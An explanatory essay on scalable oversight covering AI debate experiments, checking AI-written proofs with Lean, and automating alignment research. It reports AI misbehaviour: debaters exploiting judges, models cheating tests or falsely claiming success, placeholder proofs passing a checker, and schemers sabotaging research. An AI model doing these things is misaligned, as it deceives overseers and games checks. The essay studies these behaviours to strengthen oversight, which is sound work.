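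A programmer who followed this rule would have to explain why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the version of an argument that people can judge may be far too long for an AI to produce, even when the AI's own version is short. Suppose the climate theory takes a million steps in the AI's own terms, and each expands into 10,000 steps for people. At 1,000 steps a second, the AI would need 116 days to write them out.

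### Giving odds on each claim

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a form of debate meant to leave most of the argument unwritten without letting a debater hide flaws in it. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true, but doesn't have to find a false one. Alice then picks one of the claims, says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and splits that claim further. At the end, a person judges a single small claim. Alice gains or loses depending on how far off Bob's estimate was and whether she named the right direction.

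Suppose Alice makes ten claims and one is false, but neither AI knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice picks one and says that 90% is too low. Nine times out of ten the claim is true, and she gains 10 points because Bob was off by 10. One time in ten it is false and she loses 90. So on average she gains nothing by hiding the flaw from herself as well as from Bob.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a suitable Bob exists for any Alice and needs only a limited multiple of her computing power. That multiple grows roughly eightfold with each additional claim in a split, so Alice has to divide her argument into a few claims at a time. An honest Alice can be sure of winning only if she knows the answer to every smaller question her argument raises and her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims change the probability of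 the conclusion only slightly.

Research on a drug illustrates stability. If 200 of 300 studies find that the drug works, 49 of those 200 could turn out to show the opposite and most studies would still favour it. A conclusion that depends on 100 claims all being true is much less stable. If each claim has a 1% chance of being false and the errors are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one is false. The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct, because it cannot distinguish them from false ones. This protects the judge, but people may miss a true theory because the AI cannot find a robust way to argue for it.

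The paper's main theorem is about how to catch hidden flaws in arguments. The July 2026 version corrects an error in the theorem as it appeared in an earlier preprint. The error came from the original definition of stability, and three of the present authors found and fixed it.

### Experiments with judges

Early experiments often gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debate helped weaker judges when the debaters could read a passage hidden from the judge. Some of that benefit probably came from quoting the passage. In the same year, Kenton and colleagues let the judge see everything, and the benefit was weak or absent.

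Elasky and colleagues gave AI judges full programming tasks and visual logic puzzles, along with a stronger AI's answers. In one condition the stronger AI defended its answer alone, and in the other a critic could agree or object. The critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models, and made no difference in the other two. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its objections. In the two pairings where it made no difference, the judge tended to summarise the objections instead of checking them.

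Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and rebuttals added nothing measurable. A short exchange may therefore be almost as useful as a long one, which would help people with a deadline. But the result comes from only five pairings, and a judge can test an objection to a program by working through an input on which the program fails. Objections to a new scientific theory may be harder to settle in one exchange.

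Debate also becomes less reliable as the gap in ability grows. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels and colleagues (2025) treated oversight as a contest and measured ability with Elo ratings, which are used in chess. A chess player rated 400 points higher than an opponent should score about ten times as much. They estimated how often a trusted AI could successfully oversee an AI rated 400 points higher, when that second AI may in turn oversee a stronger one. The rate was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for the deception game Mafia, 10.0% for finding a backdoor in computer code and 9.4% for a war game. All four rates fell further when the overseen system was stronger.

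Some judges may do better if the AIs try to resolve their disagreement together. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), this approach raised the weakest AI judges' performance by 6.3% compared with debate, but lowered stronger judges' performance by about 3%.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) provides the most relevant evidence on human judges, from five experiments with 507 people. The questions concerned ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. Each person chose between two claims, one true and one false, and then chose again after reading an exchange. In a debate, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each made three statements of up to 100 words. For comparison, other people questioned a single AI that defended an assigned answer.

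| What people did in Carro and colleagues' experiments | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Questioned one AI that defended an assigned answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate and took a weighted vote in a group | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate helped people who started out misinformed, but a single advocate did not. The 57.6% accuracy is still modest, since guessing would be right half the time. The researchers had arranged for about half the judges to begin with a false general belief about the topic, which made the task harder than it would be for people with no view. Accuracy on related questions that the debate had not covered rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

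If human judges are too slow, developers may want to use AI judges. Carro and colleagues found mixed results with AI judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall could be due to chance. They also describe two recent attempts to train AIs through debate. In one, accuracy on mathematical problems improved, but the debaters learned to exploit weaknesses in the judge. In the other, the trained AIs exploited flaws in their rewards less than AIs trained with ordinary AI feedback.

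### Persuasion without an opponent

Debate rewards AIs for convincing people, and AIs are already very good at this. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had AIs and people try to change strangers' views on British political questions. Their experiments covered 18,978 conversations. Among the human persuaders were 56 elite debaters, each with a semifinal place or better at a leading international contest. On a 100-point scale, the AIs shifted opinion 4.6 points more than the elite debaters did.

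The AIs' advantage seems to come from quantity. They wrote an average of 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the human debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AIs to human length and speed, the AIs did no better than debaters who had practised against them. Listeners were poor at noticing falsehoods. Whether they felt their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of false claims in the conversation.

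These conversations had no opponent, so they resemble the single advocate in Carro's experiments more than a debate. They do not show that an AI defending a false answer would beat an equally capable AI defending the true one. The listeners were also giving opinions on policy, not judging which of two statements was true.

The findings suggest that a judge cannot be expected to notice false claims unaided and will depend heavily on the opponent to expose them. An AI that makes 37 factual claims in a conversation, roughly the average in the study, gives its opponent a lot to answer. Irving and colleagues proposed that a debater should win by showing that one of the other side's claims is false, even without answering the rest. This would make it risky to flood the judge with weak claims. But they feared that the judge might still believe the unanswered claims.

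A human scientist who had to argue against the climate AI would probably be at a disadvantage, even if she were right. The governments could reduce this disadvantage by limiting how much and how fast the AI may write. They could also have another AI argue against it and leave the scientists to judge.

### A debate with no agreed premises

Suppose the governments choose an opposing AI, and the two AIs dispute whether the first AI's 100 million words of reasoning contain a mistake. Irving and colleagues note that debaters can treat even a continuous argument like the list of payments, by stating what its first half establishes and then choosing which half to dispute. Twenty-seven rounds of halving would reduce 100 million words to one word. At one day per round, the judges would finish in 27 days.

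That estimate assumes that each round takes only a day. In the list of payments, everyone agreed on how the two halves combined to make the whole. With a new theory, the AIs may also disagree about what counts as evidence, and the judges would have to settle that before choosing a half. If each round introduced an idea that took the judges three days to learn, 27 rounds would take 81 days.

A judge can sometimes follow an inference without understanding every term in it. If both AIs accept that every "type-C ocean state" is unstable and that the Atlantic is in one, she can conclude that the Atlantic is unstable without knowing what the term means. If they disagree about whether the Atlantic is in such a state, she needs to know what the term means and how to check whether it applies. Barnes and Christiano saw a related difficulty with experts, who often trust a concept from long experience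 and cannot break it down into steps that a layperson could verify.

The dispute may also narrow to a question that nobody can answer in time. The AIs might agree on everything except how low clouds respond when the ocean warms by another half degree, and scientists might need a year of measurements to find out. The governments would then know what their decision depends on, but not whether the theory is true. A dispute over the AI's judgement about harming some regions for the sake of others could similarly narrow to how much future losses should count, which no measurement can settle.

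Irving and colleagues suggest checking whether a debate is working by asking the judge for her opinion after each statement. If she is still changing her mind after every statement near the end, the last statement has decided the verdict only because it came last. The governments would have had very little to act on if the scientists had still been changing their minds on the twenty-ninth day.

Even a firm verdict may not be enough. If the theory had a 90% chance of being right before the debate, approval by judges who pick the correct side 57.6% of the time, whichever side that is, would raise that chance to only about 92%. The governments may need 99.9%. Climate scientists would surely do better than members of the public, but they would be judging a much harder question.

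A successful objection is more informative than a failure to find one. If the opposing AI shows that the theory leaves out measurements that contradict it, the scientists can confirm this and the governments have a strong reason to wait. If it finds nothing, the theory may be sound, the flaw may be too hard to find, or both AIs may hold the same false belief about the climate, which neither would dispute. The governments could make a shared error less likely by choosing an opponent from a different developer, although AIs that learned from the same scientific papers might still make the same mistakes.

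The governments may get more from a narrower debate about whether the thirty-day deadline is real. An AI that wins by discrediting the deadline has good reason to look for the weakest assumption behind it. If the deadline turned out to depend on readings from a single group of ocean buoys, scientists could check them against other countries' instruments within days.

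## Mathematics produced faster than people can check it

The judge of a debate checks only the steps that the two AIs dispute. In mathematics, people can often check more, because a conclusion can come with a proof that a reader can follow from beginning to end. If people can't check an AI's proofs as fast as it writes them, they probably won't keep up with its work in climate science and ethics either. But mathematicians had trouble checking very long proofs decades before AI began to write them.

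### Two proofs that nobody could fully check

The four colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries share a colour. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, and eleven years passed before Percy Heawood found the mistake in it. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced the problem to nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries and used more than a thousand hours of computer time to check them all, which no mathematician could repeat by hand.

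In 1979 the American philosopher Thomas Tymoczko questioned whether the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem was a proof. Mathematicians had always been able to read through a proof and confirm it for themselves. Tymoczko imagined a brilliant Martian mathematician called Simon, whose colleagues start to accept results that he claims to have verified but whose proofs he finds too long to write out. They justify these results with the words "Simon says". Tymoczko thought that an appeal to a computer has the same logical form, and that it deserves more respect only because people have evidence that computers are reliable. Accepting the theorem therefore meant accepting something like an experiment as part of a proof.

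The second case took even longer to settle. In 1611 Johannes Kepler conjectured that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. In 1998 Thomas Hales, an American mathematician, announced a proof consisting of about 250 pages of argument and three gigabytes of computer programs and data. The *Annals of Mathematics* gave it to a panel of twelve referees, who reported in 2003 that they were 99% certain it was correct but could not certify all the computer calculations. The journal published a version in 2005.

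Hales was not satisfied with 99% certainty, and in 2003 he started a project to have a computer check every step of his proof. He expected it to take about twenty years. His team finished in August 2014, sixteen years after he announced the proof. Georges Gonthier, a computer scientist at Microsoft Research, had completed a similar check of the four colour theorem in 2005, 29 years after Appel and Haken's proof.

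### How a proof assistant works

Hales and Gonthier used proof assistants, programs that check a proof once someone has written it in a sufficiently exact language. The best-known one today is Lean. A very simple proof shows what the author has to supply:

1. A definition: a whole number *n* is even if *n* = 2*k* for some whole number *k*.
2. A statement: if *a* and *b* are even, then *a* + *b* is even.
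3. A proof: by the definition, *a* = 2*k* and *b* = 2*m*. So *a* + *b* = 2(*k* + *m*), and *k* + *m* is the whole number that the definition requires.

Lean accepts a proof only if each step follows from a definition, an earlier theorem or one of a few basic rules. The author may use any method to find the steps, including an AI that often makes mistakes. A small program called the kernel then checks the finished proof. Anyone can run the kernel or a separate checker written by someone else, so nobody has to trust the author. Simon's colleagues would no longer need to take his word for a proof, because he would have to give them every step.

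They would still have to read the definitions. Suppose the author of the proof above had allowed *k* to be a fraction. Since 3 is 2 × 1.5, it would then count as even, and Lean would accept a proof that every whole number is even. Standard definitions can also surprise a newcomer. In Lean, for example, any number divided by zero is zero, a convention that ensures every division has an answer. A theorem involving division may therefore mean something unexpected when the divisor is zero.

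Readers also have to look for gaps and extra assumptions. *Automation Without Understanding* (Park, 2026) describes two attempts to formalize an AI's disproof of a famous conjecture in Lean. In one, the automated system filled a gap in Lean's library with placeholders that passed the checker but proved nothing. In the other, the team assumed the two deepest results that the argument needed. A reader who knew the subject could see both problems in the file, but not from a message that Lean had accepted it.

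Finally, people have to decide whether the theorem matters, since Lean accepts a trivial theorem as readily as a deep one. All this usually takes much less time than reading the proof, because a statement and its definitions may fill only a few pages even when the proof fills thousands.

### The Navier–Stokes claim

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that an internal system had proved that a smooth flow obeying these equations can, in a finite time, develop a singularity, a point where the fluid's speed grows without limit. The question is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked on the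 problem and exchanged 2.7 million messages. After they found a proof, another AI put it into Lean in 17 hours. Hales's team took eleven years to do the same kind of task for a different theorem, without help from AI.

The case also shows why people have to read the statement to see what was proved, even when Lean can check the proof. The Clay Institute offers its prize for a proof of any one of four statements, labelled A to D. In A and B, a fluid with no outside force always flows smoothly. In C and D, the flow can break down, and the solver may choose a smooth outside force. According to Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?*, OpenAI claims to have proved C and D. The proof could therefore satisfy the prize rules without settling whether the flow can break down when no outside force acts on the fluid, which is arguably the more natural question.

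Recognition takes much longer than 17 hours. In late November, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* still counted this problem among the six of the seven that were unsolved.

### 722 manuscripts in one day

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the same unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the top version of its chatbot.

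Suppose an expert needs 100 hours to check each family. Checking all 372 would then take 37,200 hours, or nearly 19 years of full-time work for one person, while producing them took the equivalent of about 1,100 hours of ChatGPT Pro. If the model also spent three hours on every problem it failed to solve, its total would rise to 12,000 hours, about a third of the experts' time. As Christiano expects, a mathematician may well find it easier to check a proof than to discover it, but that doesn't help much if people take longer to check proofs than a machine takes to discover them.

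Lean could remove most of this delay, but only for results that someone has translated into it. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version. If each family has one main result, that would leave about 216 families for people to check in full, or almost 11 years of work. OpenAI had set a higher standard in August, when all ten results it published had machine-checkable proofs, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). This time it warned that some of the results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

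OpenAI withdrew three mathematics manuscripts a day after releasing a collection of 722. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a mistaken sign had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also repaired proofs and corrected claims in fourteen others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that its own audit found the problems, while a later Infobae article credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals. The three withdrawals are about 0.4% of the collection, which is only a minimum for the error rate because nobody could have read all 722 manuscripts in a day.

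### What mathematicians made of them

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or repairable and some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), he worries mainly about the proofs without a Lean version. He also wants OpenAI to publish a list of the thousands of problems its model failed to solve. If the list showed that the model had solved nearly every problem of one kind and very few of another, readers would know which manuscripts to examine first.

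Several experts had trouble even starting to check the work. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field. He thought seven were relevant and found only one with a Lean proof, and he expects the community to take time to accept the results. Another mathematician found even the summaries, which fill about 40 pages, overwhelming. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Experts who stop reading such texts could easily miss a correct proof.

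The most closely examined result concerns prime numbers. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, would, if true, show that the primes are spread out as evenly as possible. It states that the important zeros of the zeta function all have a "real part" of exactly 1/2. One of OpenAI's manuscripts claims that no zero has a real part above 7/8, and another claims a weaker bound of 11/12. Mathematicians call a result of this type a quasi-Riemann hypothesis.

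Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that experts had unpacked the argument by 19 October. On 22 October, Alexander Dunn of Georgia Tech said he believed the 11/12 manuscript was correct, though he and others were still reviewing it. He had helped develop techniques the proof uses, and people had edited that manuscript to make it easier to read. Probably few of the other manuscripts had such well-prepared readers. Even so, kwnorton's *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann* (2026) found no completed journal review of the two manuscripts by 29 October.

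By the end of November, OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts and corrected fourteen, and specialists had largely accepted at least one major result. For most of the results without Lean proofs, no independent verdict seems to have appeared. The advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted called the release the start of a process and said that people would need time to understand the work, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026).

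### A proof that nobody has read

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the full Riemann hypothesis. He released 17 million lines of Lean but no readable version, because the machine-written draft ran to more than 250,000 pages. Reading the draft once, at two minutes a page, would take more than four years of full-time work.

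The next day, independent mathematicians reported that several proof checkers had confirmed every step, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, another mathematician had revealed that Alessandro Maria Masullo was working on a 900-page proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. Experts were still working through that draft after the checkers had finished the much longer one, since length slows a computer far less than it slows a human reader.

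Lean can check the steps of Alpöge's proof, but it cannot confirm that the theorem at the top of the file is the famous hypothesis. Understanding AI's conclusion that the proof could be wrong only if all the checking programs have unnoticed bugs is therefore true only of the steps. The Hindustan Times expected that people would need weeks to check that the theorem matches the hypothesis and that nobody had left a step unfinished or added an assumption. Early checks reportedly found that the main statements use Lean's standard definitions. This is reassuring because other mathematicians wrote those definitions, and an author cannot easily adjust them to suit his proof.

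If the statement is right, the zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2, so none can have one above 7/8. OpenAI's claim would then be true even if its own proof had a gap.

### Whether a checked proof is enough

Alpöge admits he is not yet an expert in the parts of the argument that Claude worked out, and his summary of them "might make zero sense". He thinks the Lean code should settle any doubt. If he is right, Tymoczko's requirement that people be able to survey a proof no longer matters for deciding whether a theorem is true.

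There are good reasons for this view. Many theorems in number theory assume a broader version of the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge says his method also proves. A checked proof of that version would make all of these theorems unconditional at once, even if nobody understood the proof. Mathematicians already rely on many theorems whose proofs they have never read, trusting that referees have read them. Kempe's mistake went unnoticed for eleven years, and a proof checker would have caught it.

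Park disagrees, arguing that a proof is a product and understanding is a capacity. His main example is from May 2026, when an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946. The problem is to place *n* points on a plane so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. Erdős had proposed a limit on the number of such pairs, and the model found arrangements that exceed it. Nine mathematicians verified the argument and published a companion paper the same day, but they also had to discuss, simplify and improve the argument before others could build on it. Park concludes that each machine-made theorem makes people who can do this work more valuable.

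He thinks the United States is losing mathematicians. Harvard has cut its intake of doctoral students by more than half, and the University of Chicago has announced a 30% reduction. Training a mathematician takes years, so a country that discovered it needed more could not produce them in time to check an urgent result.

Park also argues that proof assistants depend on this human capacity, since people built the libraries of definitions and theorems that Lean uses. He cites the two troubled attempts to formalise the Erdős disproof, but this evidence soon became outdated, because by November AI had formalised far longer arguments in Lean. People may soon play little part in writing formal proofs, but they will still need to understand the subject well enough to notice when a formal statement is the wrong one.

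A checked proof is enough for someone who only wants to use a theorem, once a competent reader has confirmed the statement. Park's argument is stronger when people want to apply a result outside the conditions it assumes. A mathematician who understands the proof can often tell which assumptions could change without affecting the conclusion, while a reader who knows only that Lean accepted it would have to ask for a new proof for each change.

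### A theorem about the climate

Even a perfect proof about the Navier–Stokes equations would not show that water can move infinitely fast. The equations treat a fluid as continuous, but water consists of molecules. If the equations allow an infinite speed, they presumably stop describing water at that point. The climate theory in the thirty-day example raises the same question of whether the mathematics describes the real world.

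Park proposes that AI systems should put the claims that important decisions depend on into a form that a computer can check. He grants that a valid proof can still rest on false premises or answer a badly chosen question. But the requirement would help the governments, because in Lean the AI would have to write out every premise.

Suppose the AI produces a theorem that a system of ocean currents will collapse if 40 listed assumptions hold. The scientists recognise 31 as established physics or reliable measurements. The other nine are new, so nine teams can check them in parallel. Other scientists can read the definitions in an afternoon. If "collapse" turned out to mean a 5% slowdown, the governments would know that the theorem did not support the AI's warning.

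The governments can also ask for a theorem with assumptions that are easier to check. Suppose one of the nine assumptions is that clouds increase the warming by 23%, and confirming this figure would take a year of measurements. The AI could look for a proof that works for any figure between 10% and 40%. If satellite records already show that the true figure lies in that range, nobody needs to wait a year. A proof checker could confirm a new version overnight, so the AI's speed, otherwise a large part of the problem, would let it try many such changes within the month.

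Some assumptions can't be checked this way. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky's view that the methods behind Alpöge's proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". But the governments also depend on claims that nobody can test within the month. One is about how much to count losses to people not yet born. Another might be about how the deep ocean behaves in winter, which the scientists could not measure before the deadline if the AI gave its advice in May.

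## Giving the safety research itself to AI

An AI that can rework a proof overnight might also be able to work out how to make AI safe. Researchers use the term "automated alignment research" for alignment research done largely by AI systems. If it succeeded, people could have a trustworthy AI, or good ways of checking an AI, years earlier than if they did the research themselves. But they would first have to find out whether the research was right.

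### Fifty years of research in fifteen days

In 2013, people discussed online whether MIRI's small team was humanity's main hope of surviving AI. A MIRI research fellow did not think so. He argued that if 10 to 50 people could solve AI safety and build a general AI in under 50 years, then 100 to 500 AIs running 1,200 times faster should be able to do it in under a month, even if they were not much smarter than people. At that speed, 50 years of work would take about 15 days, so his estimate left some room for delays.

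He expected people to monitor and test the AIs' work. Societies can restrain human criminals, and he thought designers could restrain such AIs more easily, since they can alter an AI's inclinations, test copies of it and read its internal states. The AIs could also improve these controls as they worked.

Wei Dai replied that he could easily imagine an AI that plans very effectively but cannot solve the philosophical problems that Friendly AI seems to require solving. The fellow thought it would be enough for the AIs to predict what human philosophers would conclude. Dai answered with his objection to black-box designs, that an AI able to do this would probably already be dangerously superhuman.

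The fellow then described smaller tasks. A researcher might ask an AI for a proof that a computer can check. Or she might ask it to predict how useful she will find each of ten papers, then read one at random and score that prediction. Because the AI has no way to predict which paper she will read, it has to predict all ten well to be sure of a good score.

Dai objected that people would still do much of the work in such an arrangement. To fit fifty years of research into a month, they would have to minimize their monitoring. The fellow suggested that AIs could string many small tasks together and check one another, with people inspecting at random, though he did not claim this would be risk-free.

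### How long people would need to check it

If 100 AIs each think for the equivalent of fifty years, they produce 5,000 researcher-years of work, and 500 AIs produce 25,000. Suppose fifty people check this work, each ten times faster than a person could have written it. They check 500 researcher-years of work per year, so they need 10 to 50 years to check everything, or less if they check only part of it.

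| What the fifty people check | Researcher-years of work | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 5,000 to 25,000 | 10 to 50 years |
| The tenth that computers cannot test | 500 to 2,500 | 1 to 5 years |
| A random 1% | 50 to 250 | 5 weeks to 6 months |
| A final design and all that it relies on | 40 | 29 days |

Computers can check formal proofs and run programs against tests, but the idea that this would cover nine tenths of the work is a guess. Experiments would also slow down the AIs themselves. If training a neural network takes a week, it takes a week however fast the researchers think, so the AIs could run only two such experiments in a row in fifteen days. They would have time for 23 years of thought while waiting for each result.

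A random sample shows how common errors are, but it will probably miss a rare one. If the 5,000 researcher-years consist of 60,000 monthly reports and people read 600 of them at random, they will almost certainly come across a mistake that appears in 1,000 reports. But they have a 99% chance of missing a mistake that appears in only one, even if it ruins the whole design.

Checking only the final design is more promising, because most research ideas are abandoned and nobody needs to check those. The figure of 40 researcher-years is invented, but a finished design could well be a small part of the work that went into it. However, people would have to rely on the AIs to pick out that part, and the abandoned work might include a failed experiment that counts against the design.

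Fifty AI checkers, running 1,200 times faster than the people, could check everything in 3 to 15 days. People would then have to find out how good the checkers were, perhaps by planting errors in the work and counting how many the checkers found. A checker that found 95 out of 100 would probably be good at spotting the kinds of mistakes that people know how to plant.

### The case for an automated alignment researcher

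Jan Leike turned a similar idea into a research plan. In *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022), he argued that people can aim for a system just good enough to help them find better alignment techniques, rather than try to solve alignment once and for all. The following year, he and Ilya Sutskever led a new team at OpenAI that gave itself four years to solve alignment for superintelligent AI. According to AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), the team planned to build a trustworthy AI researcher of about human ability and use it to solve the rest of the problem.

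The plan relies on Leike's view, in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, that academic research, including alignment research, is easier to judge than to produce. He has since grown more hopeful, writing in *Alignment is not solved* that the problem increasingly looks solvable, although he notes that OpenAI's o3 lied a lot and that Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on programming tests. If developers can trust an AI somewhat short of superintelligence, they could have it put thousands of researcher-years into the problem within a few months. But Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes his warning that the problem has not been solved yet and people still have to do the work.

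A reader of *A minimal viable product for alignment* objected to choosing research by how good it looks, because a search for proposals that reviewers like will also find proposals that fool them. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 proposals would work, and reviewers approve 90% of the good ones and only 1% of the bad ones. They would approve nine good proposals and about ten bad ones, so slightly more than half of the approved proposals would be bad.

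In a related discussion, another participant noted that reviewers can reject many good proposals, since a computer can always produce more, but must avoid accepting bad ones. For 99% of the approved proposals in the example to be good, the reviewers could approve only about one in 11,000 of the bad ones. The participant doubted that people could judge so reliably without help from AI, though he was less sure that this applied to the work of the first useful systems.

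### Work that experiments can judge

Some research is much easier to judge than the rest. Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, divides it into three kinds:

- In "number go up" research, the aim is to improve a score, such as how often a model refuses to help with a crime.
- "Normal science" requires more judgement, because researchers have to design experiments and interpret the results, but new data or mathematics can show that they are wrong.
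- In "conceptual research", people can only think about a claim and argue over it. Much of philosophy is like this, and so are forecasts that people must judge before the events happen.

The classification depends on how people can test an idea, not on how original it is. Einstein's theory of relativity required a great conceptual leap, but Carlsmith does not count it as conceptual research, because physicists could test its predictions.

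Carlsmith, a philosopher, thinks a lot of alignment research is close to normal science. Researchers can, for instance, train a model to deceive and see which methods detect the deception. He wants to automate this kind of work first and then use it to find better ways of judging conceptual research. Developers could, for example, keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields reach the same results using the AI. If a method of oversight worked in this test, people would have some reason to trust it on questions where nobody knows the answer.

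He admits that such methods may be of limited use. A large team of untrained people probably could not judge a new string theory paper, even if they divided up the work and listened to AIs debate the paper. They might have to rely more on what they know about the AI that wrote it. A detective may believe a suspect's detailed alibi partly because she doubts that he could have invented it, but the same story from a superintelligence would be weaker evidence.

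Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can build an AI that does alignment research as well as the best human experts without first needing major conceptual advances. He is less sure that this will be enough. Someone still has to combine the experimental results and judge whether the next AI is safe, and this judgement is partly conceptual. The AI might also secretly pursue its own aims, which researchers call scheming. It could then sabotage its research or hold back good ideas, and scientists have rarely had to guard against that when checking each other's work.

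A reader who replied to *Can we safely automate alignment research?* raised the possibility that improving AI's abilities is easier to automate than alignment. A developer can eventually measure ability by revenue or how many chips a factory makes, and can recover from a failed attempt. Alignment depends in the end on human judgement, which may be wrong. If the reader is right, using AI to do the research would speed up both kinds of work but widen the gap between them.

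### Research that only looks right

John Wentworth doubts the plan even if no AI is scheming, because he expects delegated alignment work to contain faults that the people delegating it don't know how to look for. In *The Case Against AI Control Research*, he describes how an image search for "baby peacock" produced AI-made pictures of pretty chicks with fanned-out tails. Real peacock chicks look nothing like that, but a person who has never seen one may not notice. Someone has to check the pictures against a real chick, but nobody can observe a real superintelligence before solving how to align it.

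Wentworth calls such output "slop". He imagines a laboratory that accepts a sloppy solution, lets its AI improve itself and discovers the mistake too late. He also expects tests of the AI's research ability to mislead people, because researchers often fail to measure what they think they are measuring in a field they do not understand deeply. Abram Demski, whose work on self-trust grew out of MIRI's research, discusses this view in *Anti-Slop Interventions?*. He finds it plausible that disaster is more likely to come from slop than from scheming, and hopes for AIs that help everyone make fewer mistakes. One commenter replied that such an AI would simply be a more capable one, which suggests that building it might also bring the danger closer.

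The peacock comparison is strongest for claims about AIs that do not yet exist. Researchers can observe existing AIs and, as Carlsmith points out, run experiments on them unusually quickly. Yudkowsky would probably answer that this is not enough, because a finished design for an aligned superintelligence would be as hard to check before use as a plan for a pivotal act.

### Errors that no one put there on purpose

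In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute develop a similar worry in more detail. They imagine a series of AIs, each more capable than the last. Each AI works with people to align its successor and estimate the probability that the successor is scheming. If the estimate is low enough, the developers release the successor, and it starts work on the next one.

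MIRI's self-improving agent faced much the same problem, but it needed a proof about its successor, while these developers would have to rely on evidence. Small risks of error could also add up over the generations. If each assessment had an independent 1% chance of approving a scheming AI, the chance of approving at least one in ten generations would be almost 10%.

Bowkis and colleagues expect the AIs to make errors that people are unusually bad at noticing, because training an AI to please reviewers removes only the errors that reviewers notice. Some errors may not look like human mistakes. For example, an AI might save a secret test of another model's honesty in a file called "scheming_test.py", letting the model find out what the test is for. Today's errors are often easier to catch. On programming tasks that nobody could complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the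 time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples.

Even error-free research can mislead people who combine it badly. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next AI is not scheming. Suppose a reader starts out thinking there is a 50% chance of scheming, and each paper's findings would be twice as likely if the AI were not scheming. If the papers are independent, the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But if the reader still sees a 10% chance that all ten rest on the same false assumption and are therefore worthless, the probability is about 5%.

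An AI could select a few key papers to make this easier, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that people would then be trusting its choice. They suggest having an AI summarise a large body of research in a few new papers. A second AI would read only these and try to predict the conclusions of the original papers. If it failed, people would know that the summaries had left out something important. The fifty checkers could use a similar test on the 40 researcher-years of work they had been given to read. The test would not reveal a false assumption shared by all the original research, because an accurate summary would repeat it.

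### Ten failures that researchers can measure

The most encouraging experiment concerns failures for which tests already exist. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to look for training methods that would reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception, flattery, inventing facts and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each behaviour, five copies of Claude worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, reading earlier research, proposing methods and sharing their results. Each method could train the model for about 30 minutes on one processor.

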